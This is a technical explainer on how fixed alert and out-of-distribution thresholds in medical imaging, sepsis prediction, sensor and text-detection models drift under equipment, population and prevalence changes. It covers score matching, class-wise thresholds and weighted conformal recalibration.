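A clinic that replaced its Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the threshold could expect to flag almost four fifths fewer mammograms. It would also miss more than a third of these cancers instead of about 3%. Differences between the patients don't seem to explain this, because Blum and colleagues still found an average score about ten points lower on the Philips machine than on the Siemens after adjusting for age, breast density and medical history. The vendor had licensed the model for all three machines, and the screening programme initially didn't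 know that their scores differed.

Blum and colleagues suspect that the model saw too few Philips images in training, though they also mention differences in image processing. Separate thresholds cut the overall share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose and evaluated the thresholds on the same mammograms.

### One threshold on four scanners

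Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023). They trained a standard network to detect breast cancer and set its threshold on 3,221 cases from a Hologic scanner (A). They chose the point where sensitivity, the share of cancer images flagged, equalled specificity, the share of cancer-free images not flagged. Then they applied the same model and threshold to images from three scanners that were new to the model: an IMS Giotto in Hungary (B), and a Siemens (C) and a GE (D) in the UK.

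AUROC changed little on all three scanners, so the model still ranked cancer images above healthy ones about as well as before. But the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially on each. The paper summarises the results with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

| Scanner | Youden's index before correction | After correction |
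|---|---|---|
| B | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On scanner B, keeping the threshold cut the index by more than half. The other two rows don't show that the threshold still works as intended, because the index can stay the same when sensitivity and specificity change. For example, a sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 70% gives an index of 0.6, and so does 80% for both, but the first combination flags 30% of healthy images and the second flags 20%. The index also doesn't show whether a threshold flags too much or too little.

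Scanner B was in a different country, so the patients and clinics changed along with the equipment. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a software update. From a certain week onward, they sharpened the images from scanner A, as a manufacturer's update to its image-processing software might. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly and substantially, although the images still came from the same scanner and the same group of women.

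Real updates can be just as disruptive. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that a software upgrade on the mammography equipment roughly tripled the share of women whom a commercial model would have called back for further tests. Recalibrating the threshold cut this share from 47.7% to 13.0%, according to the accepted manuscript. With a separate threshold for each software version, the model would have called back 277 of the 303 women whose cancers were found at screening.

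Several changes can also accumulate between validation and use. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues set thresholds for Google's mammography model on data from around 2016, then ran the model silently at two British screening services from late 2023 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). After about two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new data.

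Newer machines probably account for part of the change. In the older data, the model flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. But Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in case mix and to human readers becoming more selective. The researchers aimed to bring the model's rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The new thresholds achieved this at the first service, where the model's rate was 6.7% and the first reader's was 4.7%, but at the second the model still flagged 10%, compared with the first reader's 4.7%. Two weeks of data evidently weren't enough to choose a threshold precisely, especially as the case mix varied considerably from week to week.

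### Matching the new scores to the old ones

Roschewitz and colleagues' correction requires no diagnoses from the new scanner. It has three steps:

1. Collect the model's scores on a reference set from the old scanner and on recent images from the new one, and compute what share of each set falls below every score.
2. Build a piecewise linear function that converts each new score into the old score with the same share below it.
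3. Apply this function to every later score from the new scanner, then use the old threshold.

If F_old(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of old and new scores below s, the conversion is

**corrected score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))**

Suppose 90% of films on the hospital's old scanner scored below 0.60 and 95% scored below the threshold of 0.70. On the new scanner, 90% score below 0.70 and 95% score below 0.80. The function converts 0.70 into 0.60 and 0.80 into 0.70. A film that scores 0.75 on the new scanner is halfway between 0.70 and 0.80, so its corrected score is 0.65 and the system accepts it. Without the correction, the system would have sent it to a radiologist.

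For this one decision, the hospital could get the same result by raising the threshold to 0.80. Roschewitz and colleagues prefer to convert the scores because this also preserves the meaning of every other score. On a standard measure, the average gap between the model's predicted probabilities and how often it was right was 0.13 on the reference scanner, 0.29 on a new scanner and 0.14 after the scores were converted.

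In the mammography tests, 250 cases from the new scanner, with four images each, were enough to restore the balance. Results were stable and near their best with 500 new cases and 1,000 from the old scanner. Many screening sites see 500 women within days. An OOD threshold might need more cases, because a threshold that hands off 5% or 1% depends on far fewer extreme scores than the mammography threshold, which flagged roughly a fifth of the images after correction.

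The correction also takes time to adjust. In the simulated update, Roschewitz and colleagues recomputed the conversion every week from the previous two weeks of images. In the first week after the update, the conversion was still based only on images from the old software, and it wasn't based entirely on new images until the third week. A hospital that knows the date of an update could discard the older images, but it would still have to wait for enough new ones. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest a deliberate delay of a few days so that someone can check whether anything besides the equipment has changed.

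That check matters because the method assumes that cancer is about equally common on both scanners. If the hospital installs the new scanner in a clinic for high-risk patients, more images will have high scores because more of the patients have cancer. The method would wrongly attribute the excess to the equipment and lower those scores. When the new prevalence is known, the developer can resample the reference set to match it. When the cause of a shift is unclear, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction without further investigation. Other label-free corrections have the same ambiguity, and changes in case mix can shift the scores even when the scanners stay the same.

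### From a disease threshold to an OOD threshold

None of the four mammography studies tested an OOD threshold, but they are still relevant because they show that a change of equipment can move a network's outputs without any change in the patients, even when AUROC stays high. The conversion also works on any score, including softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance.

The assumptions behind the conversion are harder to defend for OOD scores. A screening programme knows roughly how many cancers to expect per thousand women, but hardly any hospital knows what share of its films are unfamiliar to the model, and that share may be what has changed.

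OOD scores are also less likely to keep their ranking than the cancer scores from Roschewitz and colleagues' network. That network was trained on thousands of labelled images to separate cancer from healthy tissue, and it could still do so after the scanner changed. Most OOD scores come from networks that were never trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. In one of the corruption tests described earlier, the Mahalanobis score mostly ranked images backwards, and no conversion that keeps the order could have fixed that.

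If the model misreads many films from the new scanner, the extra handoffs are useful, and matching the distributions would also remove them. A hospital should therefore check the model's accuracy on some labelled films from the new scanner before correcting the OOD scores. This check requires diagnoses, which the method was meant to avoid needing, though perhaps only once per scanner.

### Moved scores and scrambled order

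Recalibration can repair drift that changes the scores but keeps their order. The software update in the first section added 0.2 to every score, so adding 0.2 to the threshold would restore every decision. Even if the change differs from film to film, some threshold will reproduce the old decisions as long as a higher old score always becomes a higher new score.

Drift can change the order in which films rank by score. In the bell-curve example from the start of this section, if a new scanner narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar films from 2.487 standard deviations to 1, AUROC would fall from 96% to 76%. The hospital could still choose a threshold that restores the 575 daily handoffs, but these would now consist of 547 familiar films and only 28 unfamiliar ones. The system would miss 72 unfamiliar films a day instead of 20. Distribution matching would produce the same result,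 and its output wouldn't reveal the problem because it compares only the overall distributions of scores.

Measurements on real equipment don't always show which kind of drift has occurred. Kelly and colleagues' stable AUROC suggests that the scores had mostly shifted. The Philips machine is harder to judge. With its own threshold, its average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6%, compared with 87.7% for Siemens and 86.8% for GE. But the Philips group had only 35 cancers, including two diagnosed within a year of a screening, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 91%. A threshold below 16 might also have caught some of the eight missed cancers, but with more false alarms. Blum and colleagues consider the results on this machine poor enough to raise the possibility of withdrawing the model from certain machines.

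### The selective-classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study what recalibration can't repair. A selective classifier is a model that can decline to answer. They compare its accuracy on the inputs it accepts with that of an ideal system that hands off wrong answers first. If the model is right on a share a of all inputs and accepts a share c, the ideal accuracy is

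**ideal accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a**

Suppose a model reads 90% of films correctly. With ideal ordering, it hands off the films it would misread first, so handing off 20% of films leaves every accepted film read correctly. If it hands off only 5%, the best possible accuracy on the accepted films is 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. A real system that also hands off 5% but gets 92% of the accepted films right has a selective-classification gap of 2.7 percentage points.

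Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper limit on the gap. The limit is the sum of errors from inherently ambiguous inputs, the model's limited capacity, wrong ordering of inputs and finite samples, plus a term for imperfect training and distribution shift. Recalibration that keeps inputs in the same order can't narrow the gap, because at any given handoff rate, the system accepts the same inputs as before.

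Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. For example, an input with logits (−2, −3, −3) has a confidence of 58% and one with logits (0, −0.1, −3) has 51%. At a temperature of 3, the figures are 41% and 43%, so the second input now ranks higher. Such swaps are rare, and in experiments on CIFAR-100 temperature scaling left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it can substantially reorder the inputs.

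The gap also grew under distribution shift, both on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that handing off the least confident answers no longer isolated the easy inputs. But a wider gap doesn't prove that the model's confidence has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the gap can also widen just because the model makes more mistakes.

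### Why two studies disagree about the same slides

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested their correction on Camelyon17 and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained their network on data from three hospitals and tested it on two others that stained the tissue differently. The network still ranked tumour above normal tissue, and matching the scores largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Youden's index went from 0.868 to 0.864 at one hospital and from 0.859 to 0.863 at the other.

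These results are compatible because the two studies rank the images differently. Roschewitz and colleagues rank them by the probability that they show a tumour. Rabanser and Papernot rank them by the probability that the model is right, which can be high for both obvious tumours and obviously normal tissue. A shift can change the second ranking without changing the first.

In the invented example below, a model scores six tissue images and reports a tumour when the tumour probability is above 50%. It gives every tumour image a higher probability than every normal image. A new stain then lowers the difference between the tumour logit and the normal logit by 3 for every image.

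| Image | Tumour probability, old stain | Tumour probability, new stain | Answer, new stain | Softmax score, old stain | Softmax score, new stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | 2% | 0.1% | Right | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Normal 2 | 5% | 0.2% | Right | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Normal 3 | 12% | 0.7% | Right | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Tumour 1 | 73% | 12% | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Tumour 2 | 88% | 27% | Wrong | 0.12 | 0.27 |
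| Tumour 3 | 97% | 62% | Right | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The AUROC for separating tumours from normal tissue is 100% with both stains. But a system that hands off only the image with the highest softmax score would now send a person Tumour 3, the only tumour it classified correctly, and accept both of its wrong answers. Resetting the softmax threshold can't change the order of the scores. Adding 3 back to the logit difference restores every answer and softmax score.

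So a hospital that uses softmax confidence may do better if it corrects the model's disease probabilities before computing confidence from them. The example has two classes and a uniform shift, and real stains are unlikely to be so simple. The studies also trained their networks differently, so this may only partly explain why their conclusions differ.

### Sensors outside medicine

Sensors can drift without anyone replacing or updating them. *Edge Triggering in IoT Mesh Networks* (2026) simulates sensors that detect events against background noise. A small network learns to reproduce ordinary noise, and its reproduction error is the anomaly score. The threshold is fixed at the 99th percentile of the errors on noise alone. The simulated noise then drifts by up to 6 decibels in either direction, about a fourfold change in power. When the noise grows stronger than in training, the errors rise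 even if no event has occurred. Quieter noise would presumably lower the errors, which could let weak events pass below the threshold.

A longer record comes from 16 metal-oxide gas sensors that researchers exposed to six gases over 36 months. According to *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021), the data contain drift from both sensor ageing and external influences. Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, used the data to test OOD scores. They trained on nine of the record's ten batches and tested on the tenth, each time treating one gas as unfamiliar.

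On the data from ageing gas sensors, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 62.8%, softmax confidence had 68.0%, and a score that averaged the probabilities of the network and a second type of classifier had 76.8%. On the researchers' own recordings of diseased oak roots, which lacked this long-term drift, the Mahalanobis score had 97.1% and softmax confidence had 56.7%. The best score may therefore change as sensors age, perhaps because the averages stored for the Mahalanobis score become outdated. But with only six gases, none of the differences in the ageing data was statistically significant, and the two datasets differ in much more than sensor age.

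The choice of unfamiliar gas also mattered more than the batch. The combined score's average ranged from 36% to 90% across gases and from 64% to 89% across batches. Most of the tests used training data recorded after the test batch, which no deployed system could have. The task would probably be harder with only earlier data. At an AUROC of 62.8%, a score ranks unfamiliar gases above familiar ones so unreliably that a new threshold would help little.

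As a sensor ages, the correct output for a given reading can also change while the readings still look ordinary. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes data from a low-cost air-quality sensor beside an Italian road. The models learn to estimate carbon monoxide from the sensor's readings before December 2004 and are then tested on readings from the following winter and spring.

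On each measurement, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range. But cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor's response related to the actual gas concentration. A distance score might still detect this change from unusual combinations of measurements, which the separate ranges don't show. If the combinations look familiar too, the OOD scores will stay below the threshold while the estimates go wrong. Only a comparison with a reference instrument would reveal the error.

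## Changes in who or what the system sees: what they do to a fixed threshold

A threshold can change its meaning even when all the equipment stays the same and no single film looks different. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the hospital's familiar films are either normal or show pneumonia, and that its threshold hands off 2% of the normal films and 11% of the pneumonia films. The overall false-alarm rate is an average of the class rates, weighted by how common each class is:

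**false-alarm rate = Σ (share of class k among familiar inputs × false-alarm rate of class k)**

If two thirds of the familiar films are normal and one third show pneumonia, the false-alarm rate is (2% + 2% + 11%)/3, or 5%. If a bad winter reverses the proportions, the rate rises to (2% + 11% + 11%)/3, or 8%. With 9,900 familiar films a day, false alarms rise from 495 to 792. This is pure label shift, and an engineer inspecting individual films would find nothing wrong.

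### How unequal the classes are

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues measured these differences on image classifiers in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They set one threshold to accept 95% of familiar images overall, then computed the false-alarm rate for each class. The table shows their results for the maximum-logit score.

| Familiar images | Number of classes | Lowest class rate | Highest class rate |
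|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 0% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% | 16.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0% | 27.1% |

Chance probably explains part of the ImageNet range, because the standard test set has only 50 images per class. It explains little of the CIFAR-10 range, where each class has 1,000. Some other scores did much worse on the traffic signs. With a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the familiar data, the detector handed off 99.2% of the images of one type of sign, although its overall false-alarm rate was 5%.

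Guarrera and colleagues measured the overall effect of label shift on CIFAR-10 by drawing random class proportions for the calibration and test data 100,000 times. The more the two mixes differed, the more the false-alarm rate varied, but they describe the typical deviation as only about one percentage point. A small deviation is to be expected, because the overall rate must lie between the lowest and highest class rates, and random mixes of ten classes rarely consist mostly of one class. With only two classes, as in the hospital example, averaging does less to steady the rate. Even a one-point rise would mean 99 more false alarms a day. Guarrera and colleagues also warn that an attacker could flood the system by submitting inputs from the classes with the most false alarms.

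### One threshold per class

Their remedy is to give each class its own threshold. The true class of a new film is unknown, so the system uses the threshold for the predicted class. The developer sets each threshold to hand off 5% of the calibration images with that prediction, then keeps the thresholds fixed.

With this method, the class rates on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 5.0% to 5.1%. If the researchers had set the thresholds on one group of images and tested them on another, chance alone should have produced differences of around 0.7 points between classes. They probably used the same images for both, so the rates would vary more between classes in a deployed system.

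The effect on misses varied by dataset. Averaged over 19 collections of unfamiliar images, the miss rate of the maximum-logit score on CIFAR-10 rose from 39% to 42%, which Guarrera and colleagues consider a slight drawback. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 73% to 71%. On ImageNet it rose from 57% to 65%, and the miss rate of softmax confidence rose from 64% to 70%.

The hospital example shows why the effect can go either way. If the scores within each class follow a bell curve, equalising the two rates at 5% means raising the pneumonia threshold by 0.42 standard deviations and lowering the normal one by 0.41. The system will then miss more of the tumours that the model labels "pneumonia" and fewer of those it labels "normal". The total number missed depends on which label the model usually gives to films it has no class for.

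Wrong predictions are a second problem, because a misread film gets the wrong threshold. Suppose the model labels 10% of pneumonia films "normal" and makes no other mistakes on familiar films. In the original mix, 6,930 familiar films a day get the label "normal", of which 330 are really pneumonia. The threshold hands off 5% of the 6,930. Now assume that it hands off 30% of the misread films, which leaves a rate of 3.75% for the true normals. When the winter reverses the mix, there are 3,300 true normals and 660 misread films, and the false-alarm rate among films labelled "normal" rises to 8.1%. Overall, the rate goes from 5% to about 6.3%. That is better than the 8% under a single threshold, but it isn't constant. (If the hospital also wants to catch the model's mistakes, it should welcome the additional misread films.)

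Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that a class with very few samples can't have a meaningful threshold. By the conformal rule described earlier, a 5% target needs at least 19 calibration films, so a disease that accounts for 1% of a 999-film calibration set, or about 10 films, can't have its own threshold. A disease with 99 films can, but its actual rate could easily be 3% or 7% instead of 5%. A developer might group rare classes under one threshold, but that brings back the original problem within the group.

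Class-wise thresholds also work only if each class keeps looking the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model outputs a set of possible labels that should include the right one at a stated rate for every class. It concludes that a model can meet that rate on average and still miss it for some classes. If the shift can take any form, unlabelled inputs aren't enough to set the right thresholds, so someone has to label examples from the new setting.

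### When unfamiliar inputs become rarer or commoner

The proportion of unfamiliar inputs can also change. In the outbreak described in the first section, both error rates stayed the same, but the share of handoffs that were warranted more than doubled. The opposite change, a fall in the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, is more common in research, because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of rare cases than a clinic sees.

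*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition for systems that detect early cancer in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that doctors monitor by regular endoscopy. These systems detect disease, but the same arithmetic applies to out-of-distribution detectors. The full test set had 3,232 images with cancer or its precursors and 23,176 without. At a threshold that caught 90% of the diseased images, 32% of the best system's alarms were correct. The organisers then resampled the diseased images to one for every hundred healthy ones, which they consider closer to practice. The share of correct alarms fell to 3.5%, which means about 28 false alarms for each correct one.

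This could happen without any change to the detector. The first figure implies a false-alarm rate of about 27%, and at that rate the formula from the first section gives a precision of 3.3% at one in a hundred. The system's AUROC was 92%, and no team reached 4% precision at the realistic ratio.

Jaspers and colleagues note that none of the 11 teams used anomaly detection, which learns from healthy images, and suggest that it may cope better with changes in prevalence. Anomaly detection might have lower error rates, but for any given pair of error rates, the share of handoffs that are warranted falls as the targets become rarer, whatever kind of score is used.

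A change in prevalence also raises the question of whether the old threshold is still the right one. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) finds on 30 medical image tasks that such changes can make a model's decision rule suboptimal, even if the method's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For an OOD score, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is the point above which

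**(density of unfamiliar scores / density of familiar scores) > (share familiar / share unfamiliar) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)**

With the bell curves from the previous section, a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and 20% misses. This is the best threshold for a stream with 1% unfamiliar films if a miss is about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. If the unfamiliar share rises to 3%, the best threshold drops to 1.19. Lowering the threshold to that level would cut daily misses from 60 to about 30 but raise handoffs from 725 to about 1,400. So a hospital that keeps its threshold during an outbreak preserves both error rates but probably reviews too few films. Raising the threshold to protect the radiologists' time would move it in the wrong direction, at least if they can handle the extra work.

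### What it does to the reviewers

A handoff helps only if the person who receives it notices the problem. If the system hands off 80% of unfamiliar films and radiologists recognise 85% of those, the combined detection rate is 68%. Jaspers and colleagues cite visual search research showing that people disproportionately overlook rare targets. A radiologist who finds nothing unusual in 28 films in a row may therefore be more likely to miss the problem in the next one. They also warn of alarm fatigue, in which frequent false alarms wear down clinicians' attention and trust. The competition didn't measure either effect, so it is unclear how low the warranted share can fall before reviewers become much less accurate.

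The share of alerts that reviewers find correct can be lower than the published figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of alerts were correct when each hospital stay was counted once. But the model scores each patient repeatedly, and when the researchers counted every prediction separately, only about 4% of alerts were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. They consider this rate probably unsustainable in routine care.

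### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The best-documented case of a patient population changing under a fixed threshold comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* covers four health systems that used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Its alert threshold is a risk threshold rather than an OOD threshold. The researchers counted an alert when the score reached 6, at most once per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

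| Week relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The researchers attribute the higher share of patients with alerts to cancelled elective surgery and to sicker patients among those who remained. Cancellations alone can't explain the rise to 21%. Even if none of the patients whose surgery was cancelled would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would make only 14%. The other roughly 400 alerts in the third week must have come from patients who were sicker than the usual patients, or whom the model scored differently.

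Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The study didn't check the alerts' accuracy, so the extra alerts could have been false alarms or correct warnings about very ill people. The researchers point out that even accurate alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

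Patient populations can vary just as much between hospitals in normal times. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the successor model on 227,091 hospital visits. For each health system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed | False-alarm rate | Share of correct alerts |
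|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

A threshold of 35 copied from MetroHealth to Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and probably far fewer. Differences between the patients don't explain all of this shortfall, because each health system had adjusted the model to its own historical data before using it.

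Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were right because its false-alarm rate was much lower. So it is often unrealistic to assume that both error rates stay the same when prevalence changes. Hospitals with more sepsis tend to have more complicated patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the original model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

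### One threshold on five kinds of text

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) tests fixed thresholds on a different kind of population, writers, using detectors that classify text as human- or AI-written. The researchers trained the detectors on answers to questions, chose one threshold for each on validation data, and applied it unchanged to five new kinds of text. On answers like those in training, the average of the accuracy rates for human and AI text was 98.3% for a detector based on the language model BERT and 99.5% for one based on RoBERTa. The table shows the errors on the new texts.

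| Kind of text | BERT: human text flagged | BERT: AI text missed | RoBERTa: human text flagged | RoBERTa: AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 15.3% | 51.6% | 10.7% |
| WikiHow guides | 6.6% | 31.9% | 49.2% | 20.7% |
| Reddit posts | 0.9% | 27.6% | 46.1% | 6.2% |
| Scientific preprints | 41.5% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 50.2% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

RoBERTa flags none of the human-written preprints and half of the human-written Wikipedia articles. BERT does nearly the reverse. Neither pattern would have been easy to predict from the results on the original data or from the other detector's errors. Unlike in pure label shift, the texts here differ in style, so some of the errors may come from worse ranking, which a new threshold wouldn't fix.

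A stronger detector, which adds measures such as readability to a newer language model, was more balanced but still sensitive to retraining. Across five training runs with different random seeds, its average accuracy on the new texts varied by about one point (one standard deviation), but the share of human text it recognised varied by 4.6 points. Retraining a model can therefore change the false-alarm rate for a new population even when average accuracy hardly changes.

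### Patients who are handed off more often

A false-alarm rate averaged over all patients can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 80% of the hospital's familiar films come from younger patients, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, and 20% come from older patients, with a rate of 13%. The overall rate is 5%, but the system hands off older patients' familiar films more than four times as often as younger patients'.

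A difference in handoff rates between groups isn't enough to show a problem. *FairOD* (2020), a paper on fairness in outlier detection, distinguishes a group's flag rate from its base rate, the share of its members who really are outliers. If older patients have more diseases outside the model's classes, the system should hand off more of their films. The false-alarm rate is a better comparison because it is calculated only from familiar inputs.

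The most relevant measurements come from brain scans. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six anomaly detectors on about 3,000 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. The detectors score each small volume of the brain by how abnormal it looks. The researchers fixed each detector's threshold on a validation set and applied it to a separate group of healthy people. With all six detectors, the share of healthy tissue flagged as abnormal rose with age and was higher in men than in women. These differences were generally smaller for the more accurate detectors.

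The result makes sense because normal ageing changes the brain. It also shows that including older people in the training data doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A hospital that takes over a geriatric clinic therefore has reason to expect more false alarms from such a detector. Frotscher and colleagues suggest setting thresholds by scanner or demographic group, but they didn't test this. Their rates are for parts of a scan, so we can't tell from them how many more patients a hospital would hand off.

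In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray disease classifiers and gave each a single threshold, chosen to catch 80% of positive validation images. At one hospital, the median gap in false-alarm rate between the highest and lowest racial groups was 12 percentage points, compared with about 4 expected by chance. At a second hospital, it was 6 points, compared with about 3 by chance. No model showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital. The test could have missed moderate differences, so this doesn't prove that the models rank every group equally well, but the threshold is the obvious first thing to check as a cause of the false-alarm gaps.

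A group with fewer false alarms could also have more missed positives. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model flagged 13% of healthy X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% from White patients, but it caught only 50% of positive X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% from White patients. If an OOD score behaved similarly, the group with more false alarms would wait more often for an unnecessary review, and the other group would more often get an automatic answer when it needed a radiologist.

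The differences stayed about as large when Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained the image encoder on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, or used an encoder with random weights. They didn't test separate thresholds for each group, which might help. A hospital would need enough calibration films from every group to set those thresholds. It could easily justify a threshold that depends on the X-ray view, but one that depends on race would be much more contentious.

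To find such differences, an audit has to compare false-alarm rates at the alert threshold. Wong and colleagues compared AUROC and typical scores instead, and found no major differences between demographic groups beyond what the groups' sepsis rates would suggest. An audit also has to treat patients, rather than images, as independent. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the racial labels at random, so that any difference was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a difference in false-alarm rates 52% of the time, while one that resampled whole patients did so the expected 5% of the time.

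## Resetting the threshold from unlabelled data

Automatic recalibration is attractive because the software can respond before anyone has labelled a film. Comparing false-alarm rates requires a radiologist to identify which films were familiar, but the scores are available as soon as the films arrive. When the new scanner in the first section doubles the false-alarm rate, the network goes from about 24 handoffs an hour to about 45. Chance alone would rarely add more than ten, so an engineer could notice the change on the first morning. Misses take much longer to measure. At validation, only about one accepted film in 470 is a missed unfamiliar one, so radiologists would have to read about 4,700 accepted films to find ten.

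Unlabelled data could also improve a threshold when nothing has drifted, by showing where the unfamiliar scores lie. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) gives an example with overlapping bell curves in which using this information lowers the threshold from 1.96 to 1.35. The detector then handles 91% of familiar inputs correctly, 4 percentage points fewer than before, and 90% of unfamiliar ones, about 40 points more. In the hospital network, changes of that size would catch 40 more unfamiliar films a day but cause almost 400 more false alarms, so they would be worthwhile only if a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm.

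However, as with matching scores between scanners, unlabelled data doesn't show whether familiar films now look different or more unfamiliar films are arriving, so every method below relies on an assumption about the cause.

### Giving some calibration films more weight

Suppose the network takes over the geriatric clinic, and older patients' share of the familiar films rises from 20% to 60%. At the previous section's false-alarm rates of 3% for younger patients and 13% for older ones, the overall rate rises from 5% to 9%. The calibration set includes films from older patients, but too few for the new mix. The hospital can correct for this by giving each of those films more weight.

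Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give each calibration film a weight w, which is how common such films are among new familiar inputs divided by how common they were among the old ones. Without their random tie-breaking, the p-value of a new film x is

**p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration films that score at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration films)**

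If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

For example, a calibration set might contain 100 films, 80 from younger patients and 20 from older ones. Each younger patient's film gets a weight of 40%/80% = 0.5 and each older patient's film a weight of 60%/20% = 3, so the weights of all 100 films add up to 100. A new film arrives from an older patient, and four calibration films score at least as high, one from a younger patient and three from older ones. The ordinary p-value is (1 + 4)/101, or just under 5%, so a system with a 5% target hands the film off. The weighted p-value is (3 + 0.5 + 9)/103, or 12%, so the system accepts it.

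Correct weights bring the overall false-alarm rate back to at most 5% on average. Older patients would still be handed off more often than younger ones, because weighting moves everyone's threshold by nearly the same amount.

The method assumes covariate shift, so the films from the clinic's older patients must look like the older patients' films in the calibration set. The new inputs must also overlap with the old ones. Suppose only 1% of the old films came from older patients, and the calibration set contains one such film. Its weight is 60, and the total is still about 100. A new film from an older patient then has a p-value of at least 60/160, or 37.5%, however strange it looks, so the system could never hand one off. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that no weighting can correct for regions with no calibration data, which would be the case if every film from a new scanner looked different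 from every old film. Weighting therefore seems better suited to changes in the patients than to changes in the equipment.

The hospital can work out weights for age from its records. If the images themselves have changed, a developer has to estimate the weights, for example by training a second classifier to tell old films from recent ones and converting its odds into weights. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that the guarantee then depends on how good the estimate is. Recent films also include unfamiliar ones, so in an outbreak the second classifier could give extra weight to the calibration films that most resemble the new disease. This would raise the p-values of the films the hospital most wants to catch.

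Both main extensions to unfamiliar-input detection avoid this problem through their assumptions. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) requires a known shift. Jin and Candès let chosen features, such as age, shift freely and flag only inputs that are unusual given those features. They also show that weighted p-values can lack the kind of dependence that justifies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and they provide a replacement.

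### Splitting each batch in two

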